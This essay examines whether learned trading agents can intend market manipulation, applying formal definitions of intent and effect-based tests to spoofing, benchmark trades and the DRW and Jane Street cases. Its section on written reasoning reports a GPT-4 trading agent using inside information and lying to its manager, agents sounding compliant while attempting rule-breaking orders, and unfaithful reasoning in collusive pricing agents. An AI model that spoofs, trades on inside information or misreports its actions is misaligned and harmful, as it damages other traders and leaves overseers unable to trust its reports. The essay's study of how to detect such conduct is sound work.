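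## Can intent be found in a learned policy?

A learned policy can satisfy several technical definitions of intent, because those definitions depend on what an agent would have done in different circumstances and don't require consciousness. For a large order that the agent later cancels, they suggest asking whether the agent would have placed it if other traders couldn't see it, and whether it would have done so if it couldn't cancel. The answers are good evidence of what the order was for, but they don't establish that anyone is guilty of manipulation.

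### The argument that nobody intended it

A firm whose agent has learned to spoof might defend itself like this:

1. Manipulation requires intent.
2. Intent requires a mind that aims at an effect.
3. A learned policy has no such mind.
4. So a learned policy cannot manipulate the market.

The first claim is true of the US ban on spoofing, though not of the EU's civil rules. As Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, intent is part of the definition of spoofing, so where the claim is true, conduct without intent isn't spoofing at all. Unlike a killing, which is still a killing if nobody meant it, cancelling a large bid is an ordinary event unless there was intent behind it.

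A 2025 legal commentary published by Mondaq shows how the defence might work. In its example, a small firm tells its AI agent to obey securities law, without realising that the agent's training material contains US statutes from before the 2010 spoofing ban. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a lot of it. Prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone, because no employee knows about the spoofing and a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* describes the same difficulty, that securities law depends on finding out "who decided what, and why".

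This argument is strong for the people at the firm but weaker for the agent. If an agent reads a statute, concludes that a tactic is legal and then uses it, its behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning intentions. It is less clear whether an agent like Byrd's has intentions, since it has only a learned estimate of what each action is worth.

Ashton disputes the claim that intent requires a human mind, pointing out that courts already convict companies of crimes and that New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food. A sceptic could answer that companies consist of people and that crows may be conscious. A more useful way to find out whether intent needs consciousness is to define intent precisely and see whether the definition includes consciousness.

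### Definitions that do not mention consciousness

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using only how likely an agent thinks each consequence is and how much it values each outcome. The central idea is that an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the action not produced that effect.

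Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay Bob anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even if he knew it would happen.

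Both papers state the condition by guaranteeing the effect and asking whether another action then becomes at least as good:

value of what the agent did ≤ value of an alternative, with the effect guaranteed

Intent is harder to test for when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who wants Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb at the table where they will have lunch. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under a test that covers only one death at a time, he therefore intended neither. The full definition also covers effects taken together, and uses the smallest set that would remove the agent's reason to act if those effects were going to happen anyway.

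Ashton's definitions come from legal precedent. An agent directly intends a result if it has a choice, can observe the result, foresees that its action could cause it, and aims at it. The agent also intends the steps necessary to reach that result. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

The law also recognises *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that a person knows are virtually certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money doesn't need the passengers to die, so their deaths are unintended under the other two definitions. Criminal law can still treat the bomber as intending them. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), extends the counterfactual definitions to cover such side effects.

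None of these definitions requires the agent to feel or experience anything, and they at least give a tester something to measure. A reader who thinks they leave out something essential to intent is disagreeing about how to define it.

### Hiding the order and barring its cancellation

Consider again the trader who offers 100 shares at $100.01 and places a bid for 1,500 at $100.00. Suppose that displaying the bid makes the small sale more likely, which is worth 50 cents on average, and that placing it costs 10 cents in fees and tied-up money. The bid has a 2% chance of filling if the trader cancels it after the sale, and a 60% chance if it has to stay in the book. Three traders might place it:

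- A *spoofer* doesn't want the 1,500 shares, and would lose $15 if the bid filled.
- An *opportunist* would gain $1 if the bid filled before the small sale, and lose 50 cents if it filled afterwards.
- A *market maker* wants the shares and would gain $15 from a fill. But if it can't cancel, there is a 10% chance that bad news will arrive and somebody will sell to it at the old price, which costs it $150.

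| Trader | Ordinary conditions | Bid hidden | Cancellation barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofer | +$0.10 | −$0.40 | −$8.60 |
| Opportunist | +$0.42 | −$0.08 | +$0.13 |
| Market maker | +$0.70 | +$0.20 | −$6.50 |

*Expected value of placing the large bid, using invented figures. Only the market maker faces news.*

A trader places the bid only if its value is positive. If the bid were hidden, the spoofer and the opportunist would not place it, because both depend on other traders' reactions, but the market maker still would.

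Barring cancellation stops the spoofer too, but it also stops the market maker, who risks losing money by leaving a bid in the book when news arrives. A test that only bars cancellation would therefore flag honest market making as manipulation. A better version would let the agent cancel after news but not merely because its small order has filled. The market maker's bid would then be worth about $8.50, while the spoofer would still lose several dollars.

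The hidden-order test also needs care. In this example, the market maker's bid would be worth placing either for the shares alone or for its effect on the small sale alone, so the market maker is in Louis's position and intends both effects under the full definition. This doesn't make it a spoofer, because other traders who see its bid and infer that somebody wants to buy 1,500 shares are right. Honest traders often want others to see their orders. A large buyer may display a bid to attract sellers, and would get fewer fills if the bid were hidden. A tester should therefore check which order benefits from the visibility, since spoofing helps the order on the other side of the book.

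Existing experiments come close to these tests but don't quite run them. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reports that Byrd's agent could discover spoofing "so long as it could place and cancel limit orders". But Byrd's restricted agent could do neither, so the comparison doesn't show what an agent would do if it could place limit orders but not cancel them.

### Misleading others and planning to cancel

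The opportunist shows that a trader can intend to influence others without caring much about cancelling. It plans to cancel its bid after the small sale, but it would place the bid even if it couldn't cancel. It places the bid to make other traders react, and cancelling only makes the bid slightly more profitable.

The two aims diverge further in Cartea and colleagues' model, where the agent never decides to cancel and may benefit from a fill. At most one share of a large order can trade in this model, so a one-share bid would work just as well if the book were guaranteed to tilt anyway. Under the formal definitions, the agent therefore chooses the large size in order to tilt the book, even when it would also benefit from buying the share.

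A trader can also intend to cancel most of its orders without needing to mislead anyone. For example, a trader who wants 100 shares might bid for 100 on each of three exchanges, planning to cancel the remaining bids as soon as one fills. Because the trader knows the bids overstate demand, a strict court might find oblique intent to mislead. However, the CFTC's allowance for good-faith cancellations would probably protect the trader from a spoofing charge.

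It therefore matters which intent a rule mentions. The US futures ban mentions only the intent to cancel, so it is hard to apply to the opportunist. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Rule 575, which Starkweather and Nelken (2019) quote in *Artificial Intent*, separately prohibits orders that a trader intends to cancel and messages that a trader intends to mislead others. An exchange could use the second prohibition against an agent that would accept having its orders filled.

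An intent to cancel may be easier to find in a learned policy than in a person. If the agent has stopped learning, a tester can copy it at the moment it places the bid, run it forward through many simulated futures and count how often it cancels. Courts would still have to decide how to treat a conditional plan, since honest traders also plan to cancel in some circumstances. Ashton reports that courts have disagreed about conditional intent. In *Holloway v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected a carjacker's defence that he would have killed the driver only if the driver had refused to hand over the keys, but other courts have found conditional intent insufficient for some crimes.

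The hidden-order test is not enough to prove an intent to mislead. In English law, the civil wrong of deceit requires a person to know that a statement is false and to intend somebody else to act on it. Hiding the order tests whether the agent relies on other traders acting on it, but not whether the agent knows the order gives a false impression. A simple policy may not represent other traders' beliefs at all.

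### Rewarded effects and intended effects

A trained agent doesn't necessarily aim at the effect that earned it reward during training. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin, so by their definition it intended to get it.

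A trading agent may likewise have learned only to post a large bid whenever it holds stock. Byrd's agent has no input that records whether other traders can see its orders. If a tester hid the orders, the trained agent would probably keep posting bids, at least until it noticed that prices weren't rising, and the tester would find no intent to influence anyone. If the developer instead trained a new agent in a market with hidden orders, that agent would have no reason to learn the habit. This second experiment would show that training produced the habit because of its effect on other traders, but not what the original agent was aiming at.

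A tester can learn more about a trained agent by changing something it does observe. Cartea and colleagues' agent sees the order-book imbalance, so the tester could show it a book that is already buy-heavy. If the agent then offers its shares for sale immediately, and posts large bids only when the book isn't buy-heavy, it evidently posts them partly to make the book buy-heavy. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition would count this as intent.

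They acknowledge that this definition is very broad. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so by this definition it seems to intend warmth. They consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent that adapts to changes in its environment. By that standard, it is doubtful that a policy that reacts to one number has intent. The case for intent would be much stronger if an agent found a new way to influence other traders when the old one stopped working.

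### Access to the agent and the market

Ashton thinks investigators have an advantage with algorithms because they can look inside them. This was easier with older trading programs. Starkweather and Nelken note that Coscia gave his programmer explicit if-then instructions, whereas the designers of a neural network often can't explain why it produced a particular output.

Even a readable policy may not show why the agent acts as it does. Many RL agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn what actions are worth without explicitly predicting their effects. In the example above, such an agent might estimate that placing the bid is worth 70 cents. The estimate would be the same whether the money came from buying shares at a good price or from misleading other traders. Ashton suggests that these estimates still amount to implicit plans, because they carry information about future rewards back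 to earlier actions. But a court that required the agent to have foreseen a particular effect might not be satisfied with a single number.

The hidden-order and no-cancellation tests avoid this problem because the tester only has to run the agent. But the tester still needs a working copy of the agent and a market to run it in, and a regulator with only an order log has neither.

A live market is a poor place to run these tests. The same moment never occurs twice, and exchanges typically fill visible orders before hidden ones at the same price, so hiding an order also changes its chance of trading. A simulator solves both problems, but its results depend on how its designers think other traders would react.

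Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, compare a strategy's results in two versions of the same simulated market, one in which prices respond to displayed orders and one in which they don't:

*D* = final wealth with the response − final wealth without it

A positive *D* means the strategy benefits from the way its orders move prices. *D* is close to the hidden-order test, but it measures only what the strategy gains from the price response. Nandi and colleagues point out that a strategy can have a positive *D* and still lose money overall, and that *D* isn't a legal measure. In the earlier example, all three traders have the same *D* of 50 cents, but only the market maker's bid would still be worth placing without that benefit.

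### What written reasoning can show

Traders built on large language models can state their reasons in words, which would make their purpose much easier to discover if those statements were reliable. After surveying research on such agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that a stated reason should be tested and can't be taken as a record of why the agent traded.

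They cite several kinds of evidence. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 a trading job, put it under pressure and passed it inside information. It usually used the information and seldom told its manager the real reason for the trade. In another, researchers asked models which inputs had mattered to their financial classifications, and the explanations didn't match what had driven the answers. A third study recorded trading agents' written statements separately from their attempted orders, and found that agents could cite the rules and sound compliant while attempting orders that broke them.

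The GPT-4 agent gave its manager a false account of a trade, which suggests that a firm should keep records beyond the agent's final report. The mismatched explanations are more troubling for an investigator because nothing suggests an attempt to hide anything, and a model may be unable to report what influenced it.

Training can make the written reasoning even less reliable. Ren and colleagues point out that some developers use RL to tune language models directly on trading results. The reward then shapes the reasoning as well as the trades. If a certain style of explanation accompanies profitable trades, training may reinforce that style whether or not the explanations describe how the model made its decisions.

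Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. If an agent writes that it will display a large bid to attract buyers and cancel it once its shares have sold, and then does exactly that, an investigator has good reason to believe the explanation. A harmless explanation deserves much less weight, since a model could produce one for almost any order. But an incriminating explanation can also be inaccurate. In a study of pricing agents that Ren and colleagues describe, the most collusive model stated its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning was unfaithful. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

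Investigators can combine the agent's words with the counterfactual tests by telling it that nobody can see its orders and checking whether it still places them. But the test's wording may affect the result. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 would translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A more likely explanation is that naming the explosive either revealed what the instructions were for or made the model more cautious. Similarly, mentioning that orders are invisible might trigger what a trading model has learned about the rules against spoofing. A safer test would describe the market neutrally, as one where orders are visible or one where they aren't, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

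The tester would also have to run each version many times. Ren and colleagues report that leading models made the same decision on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time, so a single changed answer could easily be due to chance.

### From the agent's intent to a person's guilt

Even if the tests show convincingly that an agent places large bids because of their effect on other traders, the agent can't commit a crime, because it isn't a legal person. This also makes it harder to convict its owner as an accomplice. Ashton explains that an accomplice's liability usually depends on somebody else having committed the crime.

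Courts have so far looked for the intent of the programmer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that an algorithm had made at about 250 times the market price, after a fault at the exchange. A programmer had set that price nine months earlier, in case the algorithm ever had to operate without market data. The exchange argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. The court considered the algorithms deterministic, so it asked what the programmer had known when writing the program. It found no proof he had known that anyone who accepted such a price would do so only by mistake, and it rejected the argument.

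That approach works poorly for a learned policy. The policy may be just as deterministic once training ends, but the programmer never chose what it does. Anyone who looked only at the programmer's state of mind when writing the training code would nearly always conclude that nobody intended to spoof.

Ashton suggests a more modest role for algorithmic intent, as evidence of what the owner knew. A developer who has seen the agent stop placing large bids when nobody can see them will find it hard to claim not to know what the bids are for. This gives developers a reason to avoid running the test. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the developer suspected the truth and chose not to look.

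## Can effects on prices and profits separate manipulation from legitimate strategy?

No test based only on prices and profits sorts every case correctly. Each of the four main tests either flags some honest trading as manipulation or misses some manipulation. Two of them work fairly well together. The first looks for trades that lose money but raise the value of another position, which catches benchmark manipulation. The second checks whether a profit depends on other traders reacting to the orders, which catches spoofing. These tests suit learning agents because they can work even when nobody intended to manipulate the market.

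### The argument that manipulation defeats itself

In 1991, the legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that nobody could define manipulation satisfactorily and that the law should abandon the concept. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) sets out Fischel and Ross's reasoning and replies to it.

Fischel and Ross thought that manipulation by real trades could not be profitable. They argued that buying barely moves the price in a liquid market, because holders will willingly sell and buy a similar security instead. If purchases did raise the price, it would be because other people suspected that the buyer had good news. They would suspect bad news when the buyer sold, and the price would fall back. The manipulator would buy at the ask, sell at the bid and lose the spread, and so would eventually learn to stop.

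They also argued that only the trader's purpose separates a manipulative trade from an honest one. Because outsiders have to guess at that purpose, a ban would also deter people who have good reasons for making trades that look the same.

Fox and colleagues answer that purchases generally do move prices, because a market maker can't tell which buyers are informed. They also reject the assumption that sales must lower prices as much as purchases raised them. In their example, a manipulator buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days, and each day's buying raises the quotes by 10 cents. The manipulator pays an average of $10.55 a share. Each day's selling then lowers the quotes by only 5 cents, so the manipulator sells at an average of about $10.75 and makes about $2,000. If the sales had moved the price as much as the purchases did, there would have been no gain.

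A manipulator needs some way to predict this asymmetry, and Fox and colleagues describe three:

- Before an earnings announcement, market makers fear that buyers have inside information, so they react strongly to an excess of purchases. After the announcement, they react less.
- Many traders may have left stop-loss orders, which trigger automatically at a set price. Purchases that set off other people's buy orders push the price up further than the manipulator's own buying would.
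- One side of the order book may be thin, so that a large order runs through it quickly.

A manipulator who wants to exploit stop-loss orders or a thin book usually has to test the market first, and an investigator can see that testing. Fox and colleagues cite Adam Clark-Joseph's research on eight high-frequency traders in a stock-index futures market, who regularly lost money on small orders and sometimes made a great deal on large ones. Clark-Joseph argues that the traders used the small orders to find out whether the book was thin. Fox and colleagues would penalise a profitable round trip that follows this kind of testing.

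That rule would need care with a learning agent, because an agent that is still exploring places small losing orders for many reasons. Those orders are little evidence of manipulation unless the agent's large trades depend on what they revealed. In the earnings case, Fox and colleagues concede that conduct alone can't distinguish a manipulator from an investor who has researched the company well. They would require direct evidence of purpose, such as an email, but such evidence may not exist for a learned policy.

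Fischel and Ross were therefore wrong that manipulation by real trades can never be profitable. The prediction that manipulators would learn to stop also fails in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulations, where the agent learned to keep manipulating because the price responded unevenly to trades of different sizes. But Fischel and Ross were right that the same trades can have an innocent or a guilty explanation, which is a problem for every test below.

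### Artificial prices

The oldest test is whether the price was artificial, meaning that legitimate supply and demand would not have produced it. The test comes from American commodities law and survives in CFTC Rule 180.2, which also requires intent. Without that requirement, anyone applying the test has to identify manipulation from the price alone.

Suppose a pension fund buys 50,000 shares and the price rises from $20.00 to $20.10. Without the fund's order, the price would have stayed at $20.00. If "artificial" means "different from what it would have been without this trader", then the fund and every other large investor create artificial prices. If the fund's order instead counts as part of demand, $20.10 is a natural price. But then the price is also natural when a manipulator buys the same 50,000 shares to raise a closing price, so a test based on artificial prices would miss the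 manipulation.

The word "legitimate" doesn't help separate manipulation from acceptable strategy, because applying it requires already knowing which is which. Fox and colleagues similarly criticize a textbook for defining manipulation as intentional interference with supply and demand without explaining what counts as interference.

The test works better on spoofing. A spoofer's large bid displays demand that doesn't exist, so there is a principled reason to exclude it when working out what the price should have been. In a real market, however, that price can only be estimated, and the two sides' experts will probably disagree about it.

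This difficulty shows in the enforcement record. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Carpenter, 2012) quotes a CFTC commissioner who said in 2010 that the agency had won only one manipulation prosecution in 35 years. That case was against Anthony DiPlacido, a broker who had overpaid for electricity futures during the settlement period to raise the closing price.

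### Less accurate prices and less liquid markets

In *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, Kyle and Viswanathan (2008) would call a strategy illegal manipulation only if it makes both prices less accurate and the market less liquid. Their definition also refers to the violator's intent to pursue such a scheme, so a version without intent has to keep only the two harms.

Requiring both harms, a less liquid market and a less accurate price, protects some useful traders. Market makers lose money to an investor who has discovered that a company is worth more than its share price, so they widen their spreads. This makes the market less liquid, but the investor's purchases make the price more accurate. A fund that must sell quickly to repay its clients may push the price below the shares' value for a while. This makes the price less accurate, but market makers profit from the fund's trades,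 so they have no reason to widen their spreads.

The ten-day manipulation that Fox and colleagues describe does both kinds of harm. The price ends about 50 cents above where it started, although nothing about the company has changed. Market makers lose the $2,000 that the manipulator gains, and lose again when better-informed traders bring the price back down. Market makers who expect such losses quote wider spreads, which makes trading more expensive for everyone. Fox and colleagues think this added cost is often the greater harm, because a price that is wrong for a few minutes or days hardly affects how companies invest.

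Their main criticism of the test is that it excuses a strategy that does great harm to accuracy and a little good to liquidity, or the reverse. To show how serious this gap is for benchmark manipulation, they use the Mulheren case described earlier, assuming for the example that the jury was right about his purpose. The 25-cent rise in Gulf + Western's share price earned Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn almost $1.7 million when they sold 6.7 million shares back to the company, while Mulheren lost $64,406 on his own trades.

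According to Fox and colleagues, Mulheren's trading did not threaten market makers, because he was like any other buyer without special information, and such buyers are good for their business. The price was wrong only briefly. The company lost because it had agreed to pay the market price. If such schemes were common, people who write contracts based on market prices would have to watch each other's trading or stop using those prices. The test misses this harm because it covers only effects within the market for the shares.

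Fox and colleagues also argue that the company could have protected itself by agreeing to pay the day's average price, because they think it is effectively impossible to manipulate that average at a profit. This seems too confident. Gulf + Western had traded only 32,000 shares that morning before Mulheren's orders, and Shearer and colleagues' simulations show that moving an average price can be profitable when the contract is large compared with the volume traded.

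Accuracy is also hard to measure. In a simulation, researchers know the asset's true value because they chose it. In a real market, they can wait to see whether the price returns to its earlier level, but it may move for other reasons in the meantime.

### Trading at a loss to gain elsewhere

Ledgerwood and Carpenter focus on a kind of manipulation they call uneconomic trading, which they define as "intentionally losing money on anomalous price-making trades" to benefit the trader's related positions. The *trigger* is the losing trade, the *target* is the position that gains, and the *nexus* is the price that connects them.

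They apply this to Amaranth, a hedge fund that traded natural gas. In 2006, its trader Brian Hunter bought futures contracts and then sold them at lower prices during the half hour that set the settlement price. Those sales were the trigger, and the target was a much larger set of swaps and options that gained when the settlement price fell. The US energy regulator found this manipulative, although an appeals court later ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction over futures trading.

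The idea explains how a small trader can move a price. A trader who is willing to overpay has few competitors, because most people are trying to buy cheaply. Other traders also assume that nobody bids more than an asset is worth to them, so they treat a high bid as information about the asset's value.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter measure the loss against the trader's best alternative. A sale that makes an accounting profit can therefore still be uneconomic if the trader passed up a better price. They admit that this makes the loss harder to prove, because a trader can usually describe beliefs under which the trade made sense.

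A simple version of the test would flag any losing trade that only another position can explain, so it would also flag ordinary hedging as manipulation. Suppose a fund owns 10,000 shares and sells futures on the same number to protect itself against a fall in price. It sells the futures slightly below fair value, which costs it $300. The sale is worthwhile only because the fund owns the shares.

This hedge differs from Amaranth's trades in how a fall in price affects the trader's other position. If the fund's futures sale lowers the share price by a cent, the fund loses $100 on its shares, so it would prefer not to move the market. Amaranth's swaps gained value when its sales lowered the price.

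Direction isn't always enough to tell manipulation from legitimate strategy, however. Suppose a dealer has promised to sell a client 10,000 shares at today's closing price. To avoid price risk, the dealer buys 10,000 shares just before the close, steadily raising the price from $20.00 to $20.04. The dealer pays $20.02 on average, receives $20.04 from the client and makes $200 from its own market impact. Fox and colleagues would penalise someone with an outside interest in a price who trades just before that price takes effect, because they think it would be "highly coincidental" to trade then for another reason. But the dealer had an ordinary reason, since it needed the shares and had to buy them around then to be protected.

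Comparing the sizes of the two positions helps with this case. The dealer bought exactly as many shares as it owed, whereas in Shearer and colleagues' simulations the contract covered four times as many units as the manipulator could hold. Ledgerwood and Carpenter likewise don't count hedging as manipulation when the other position is no larger than the risk requires. The test therefore requires knowing whether the trades lost money, whether the other position gained from the price movement, and how large that position was. An investigator may be unable to find out its size if the trader made the contract privately.

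Some manipulation involves no losing trade by the manipulator. Ledgerwood and Carpenter point out that the victims bear the losses in a pump-and-dump based on false news, and therefore treat outright fraud as a separate kind of trigger.

KeySpan, an electricity supplier in New York, held a swap that paid more when the price of generating capacity rose, which encouraged it to bid higher in the capacity market. The energy regulator cleared the company in 2008 because its bids were neither fraudulent nor uneconomic, and the market's rules allowed them. The US Justice Department then pursued the same arrangement under antitrust law, and KeySpan agreed to give up $12 million. A firm with enough market power can profit directly from raising the price, so looking for losses won't detect this kind of conduct.

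### Profits that depend on other traders' reactions

Another test is whether a strategy would still be worthwhile if no other traders reacted to its orders. "Reacting" must mean that they change their own orders or prices because of what the strategy's orders seem to reveal. If it included simply accepting an offer, every trade would depend on a reaction.

Fox and colleagues come close to this test in their account of improper purpose. They list other reasons for trading, such as having information about a company, earning the spread, investing savings or raising cash. If none of these explains a trade that the trader expects to be profitable, the profit must come from the price movement alone. They add that someone who makes such a profit by accident is not a manipulator.

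Reinforcement learning complicates that exception. An agent first profits from other traders' reactions by chance, while exploring. After thousands of rewards, it makes the trade *because* similar trades were rewarded, although it may never have formed an expectation about other traders. If a test looks only at where the profit comes from, there is no need to establish why the agent made the trade or what it expected.

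The simplest way to run the test is to hide the orders. Its main error is flagging honest advertising, such as a large buyer's bid displayed to attract sellers.

The test also misses some benchmark manipulation, because an average price includes the manipulator's own trades. In the earlier example with 120 shares, the trader's own purchases raised the average even though everyone else traded at $10.00, so this can work without anyone noticing the purchases.

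### Five behaviours under the four tests

The table applies the tests to three legitimate behaviours and two learned manipulations. "Cleared" and "caught" are correct verdicts.

| Behaviour | Artificial price | Accuracy and liquidity | Uneconomic trading | Dependence on reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker cancels on news | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Large order split into small ones | Depends on the definition | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
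| Hedge traded at a loss | Depends on the definition | Cleared | False alarm in the simple version | Cleared |
| Learned spoofing sequence | Caught | Probably caught | Missed | Caught |
| Learned benchmark trade | Depends on the definition | Missed | Caught | Often missed |

The **market maker** is the easiest case. News changed the price, and cancelling the bid helped the quotes catch up. The cancellation briefly left fewer shares on display but made the price more accurate, so it caused only one of Kyle and Viswanathan's two harms. The market maker expected to profit directly from its bid and would have placed it even if nobody could see it.

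An investor who splits an order for 100,000 shares into 200 orders of 500 doesn't want other traders to react, because they would raise their prices if they noticed the whole order. This is the reverse of spoofing, so splitting easily passes the reaction test. It isn't uneconomic either, because the investor wants the shares at the price paid. Only the artificial-price test causes difficulty. Splitting hides real demand, so someone could argue that the price is lower than it would be with full information, though few people would call that manipulation.

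The **hedge** moves the price a little and brings business to market makers, so it causes at most one of the two harms. It would be just as useful if nobody reacted to it. The uneconomic-trading test wrongly flags the hedge as manipulation unless the investigator also checks who gains from the price movement and compares the sizes of the positions.

Byrd's profit-only learner is an example of **spoofing**. It places bids that create a false impression of demand, and it profits when other traders believe that the demand is real. The uneconomic-trading test misses this because the large orders rarely trade, so they rarely lose money, while the sales they help are profitable. The accuracy-and-liquidity test gives a less certain result. Byrd's agent caused enormous losses for traders who read the order book, and such traders would sensibly become more cautious, which should make the market less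 liquid. But Byrd measured their losses and not the effect on spreads. Spoofing can also last less than a second, so a test that measures accuracy minute by minute might not detect it.

The **benchmark trade** has the opposite profile. It combines losing trades with a larger gain on the contract, which is the pattern Ledgerwood and Carpenter's test is designed to detect. The accuracy-and-liquidity test misses it because the other traders in the market benefit, and the reaction test often misses it because the trades can move the average without misleading anyone.

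Suppose an investigator flagged any strategy that failed either the uneconomic-trading test or the reaction test. This rule would catch both manipulations and clear the market maker and the split order. It would also clear the hedge after the extra checks. The profitable round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent found is harder to classify, because it involves neither an outside contract nor a sham order. The reaction test catches it only if "reaction" includes the ordinary way prices adjust to trades.

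There is a good case for including that. The test is then whether the strategy would still be worthwhile if its own orders and trades didn't move prices. Honest traders usually pay for their market impact and would rather not have any. The spoofer, the benchmark manipulator and the round-trip trader all need it. The dealer who buys before the close gains a little from it but would want the shares anyway. This broader test still flags the buyer who advertises honestly. It also requires a believable estimate of what would have happened without the impact, which is fairly easy to get in a simulator but very hard to get in court.

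### DRW's bids for an interest-rate contract

Two disputes over strategies that people designed show how well these tests work when the facts are contested. In *CFTC v. Wilson and DRW*, the CFTC accused the trader Donald Wilson and his firm of manipulating an interest-rate swap futures contract. Each day, holders received or paid cash, called margin, based on the contract's settlement price. According to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling*, the CFTC alleged that DRW placed bids during the settlement period to inflate that price and increase the payments it received.

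DRW had tried to influence the price. Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*, calls its efforts "admitted (and successful)". DRW argued in its defence that the contract was worth more than the settlement price, because the usual valuation ignored the benefit of receiving margin, and that it would gladly have traded at the prices it bid.

Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW in 2018 after a trial without a jury. The CFTC had failed to prove that the bids were at artificial prices. According to the law firm Skadden (2018), the judge rejected the theory that trading intended to affect a price is illegitimate by definition. He found that DRW's trading had "a legitimate economic rationale" and held that such trading can't be the basis for liability.

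If DRW was right about the contract's value, the effect-based tests mostly support this result, even though DRW openly intended to move the price. Its bids would then have made the settlement price more accurate, so they caused at most one of the harms Kyle and Viswanathan describe. A bid below what the contract is worth is also not uneconomic, even if the bidder gains from a higher settlement price. DRW would have wanted to buy at those prices even if its bids had not moved the settlement price.

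If DRW was wrong about the value, the same bids could fail all of these tests. The case therefore depends on how to value an unusual contract, and experts can honestly disagree about that. A firm whose learning agent had placed the bids would be in a worse position. The agent's own estimate of a bid's worth would include the extra margin, so it couldn't show that the contract was worth the price. The firm would need a separate valuation, preferably made before the agent traded.

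Skadden notes that the DRW ruling conflicts with several CFTC settlements with financial institutions. In those settlements, the agency treated trading as attempted manipulation if the trader meant to affect a settlement price, even if the trade was also a genuine hedge. On that view, the dealer who buys before the close would be attempting manipulation if it welcomed the effect of its purchases. The CFTC did not appeal the ruling, but a single trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, so the question remains open.

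### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

The dispute over Jane Street, an American trading firm, is larger and remains unresolved. On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, in an interim order issued without first hearing the firm. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) summarises SEBI's allegation that Jane Street bought large quantities of the index's shares and their futures in the morning, which raised the index, while building up options positions that would gain if the index fell. SEBI says the firm then reversed its purchases later in the day, and the index fell.

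SEBI put the unlawful gains at about ₹4,843 crore (roughly $500 million) and barred Jane Street from the Indian market until it deposited that sum. The firm paid the money into escrow and SEBI lifted the ban, but Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

Jane Street denies manipulation and has described the trades as index arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between two prices for the same thing. Suppose the bank shares imply an index level of 50,000 while the options imply 50,100. An arbitrageur buys the shares, uses options to bet against the index, and earns the 100 points when the two prices meet. If the index falls in the meantime, the arbitrageur loses on the shares but gains more on the options.

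A loss on the shares and a larger gain on the options therefore fit both accounts, so the simple version of the uneconomic-trading test can't distinguish between them. The relative sizes of the two positions would be more informative. In an arbitrage, the positions roughly balance, so a fall in the index has little effect on their combined value. If the options position was several times larger than the share purchases, the firm had mostly bet on a fall, and arbitrage would not explain the difference in size. An investigator would also want to know whether there was a gap between the prices before Jane Street started buying, because its own purchases could have created one.

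The two sides also disagree about whether the trades moved the index. Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the shares had risen or fallen regardless of the firm's trading, and had gone up while the firm was selling. This is weak evidence that the trades had no effect, since the price might have risen further without the sales. The firm also says that surveillance reports by India's National Stock Exchange in November 2024, and by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later, found no manipulation. According to Kochuveedan, those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, while SEBI's order covers a further eleven months.

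In Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026), Jane Street's lawyer also objects that SEBI picked the time periods it examined for "extended marking the close", meaning heavy trading towards the end of the day that influences the closing level. He said file data showed that part of the supporting analysis dated from 23 July 2025, nearly three weeks after the order. SEBI dismisses the firm's demand for more documents as a "fishing" exercise. Even if he is wrong about the dates, the complaint points to a weakness in effect-based tests. Because prices rise and fall all day, an investigator who chooses the window afterwards can usually find one in which they moved in the trader's favour.

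In February 2025, the exchange cautioned the firm about "large" positions, and the firm stopped trading for a few weeks. The firm says it resumed because nobody would explain what "large" meant, although an internal SEBI report had used a limit of ₹500 crore, adjusted for how strongly the options respond to the index. With a published limit, the firm would have known whether its positions were too large, but a trader can still manipulate a quiet market with a position below the limit.

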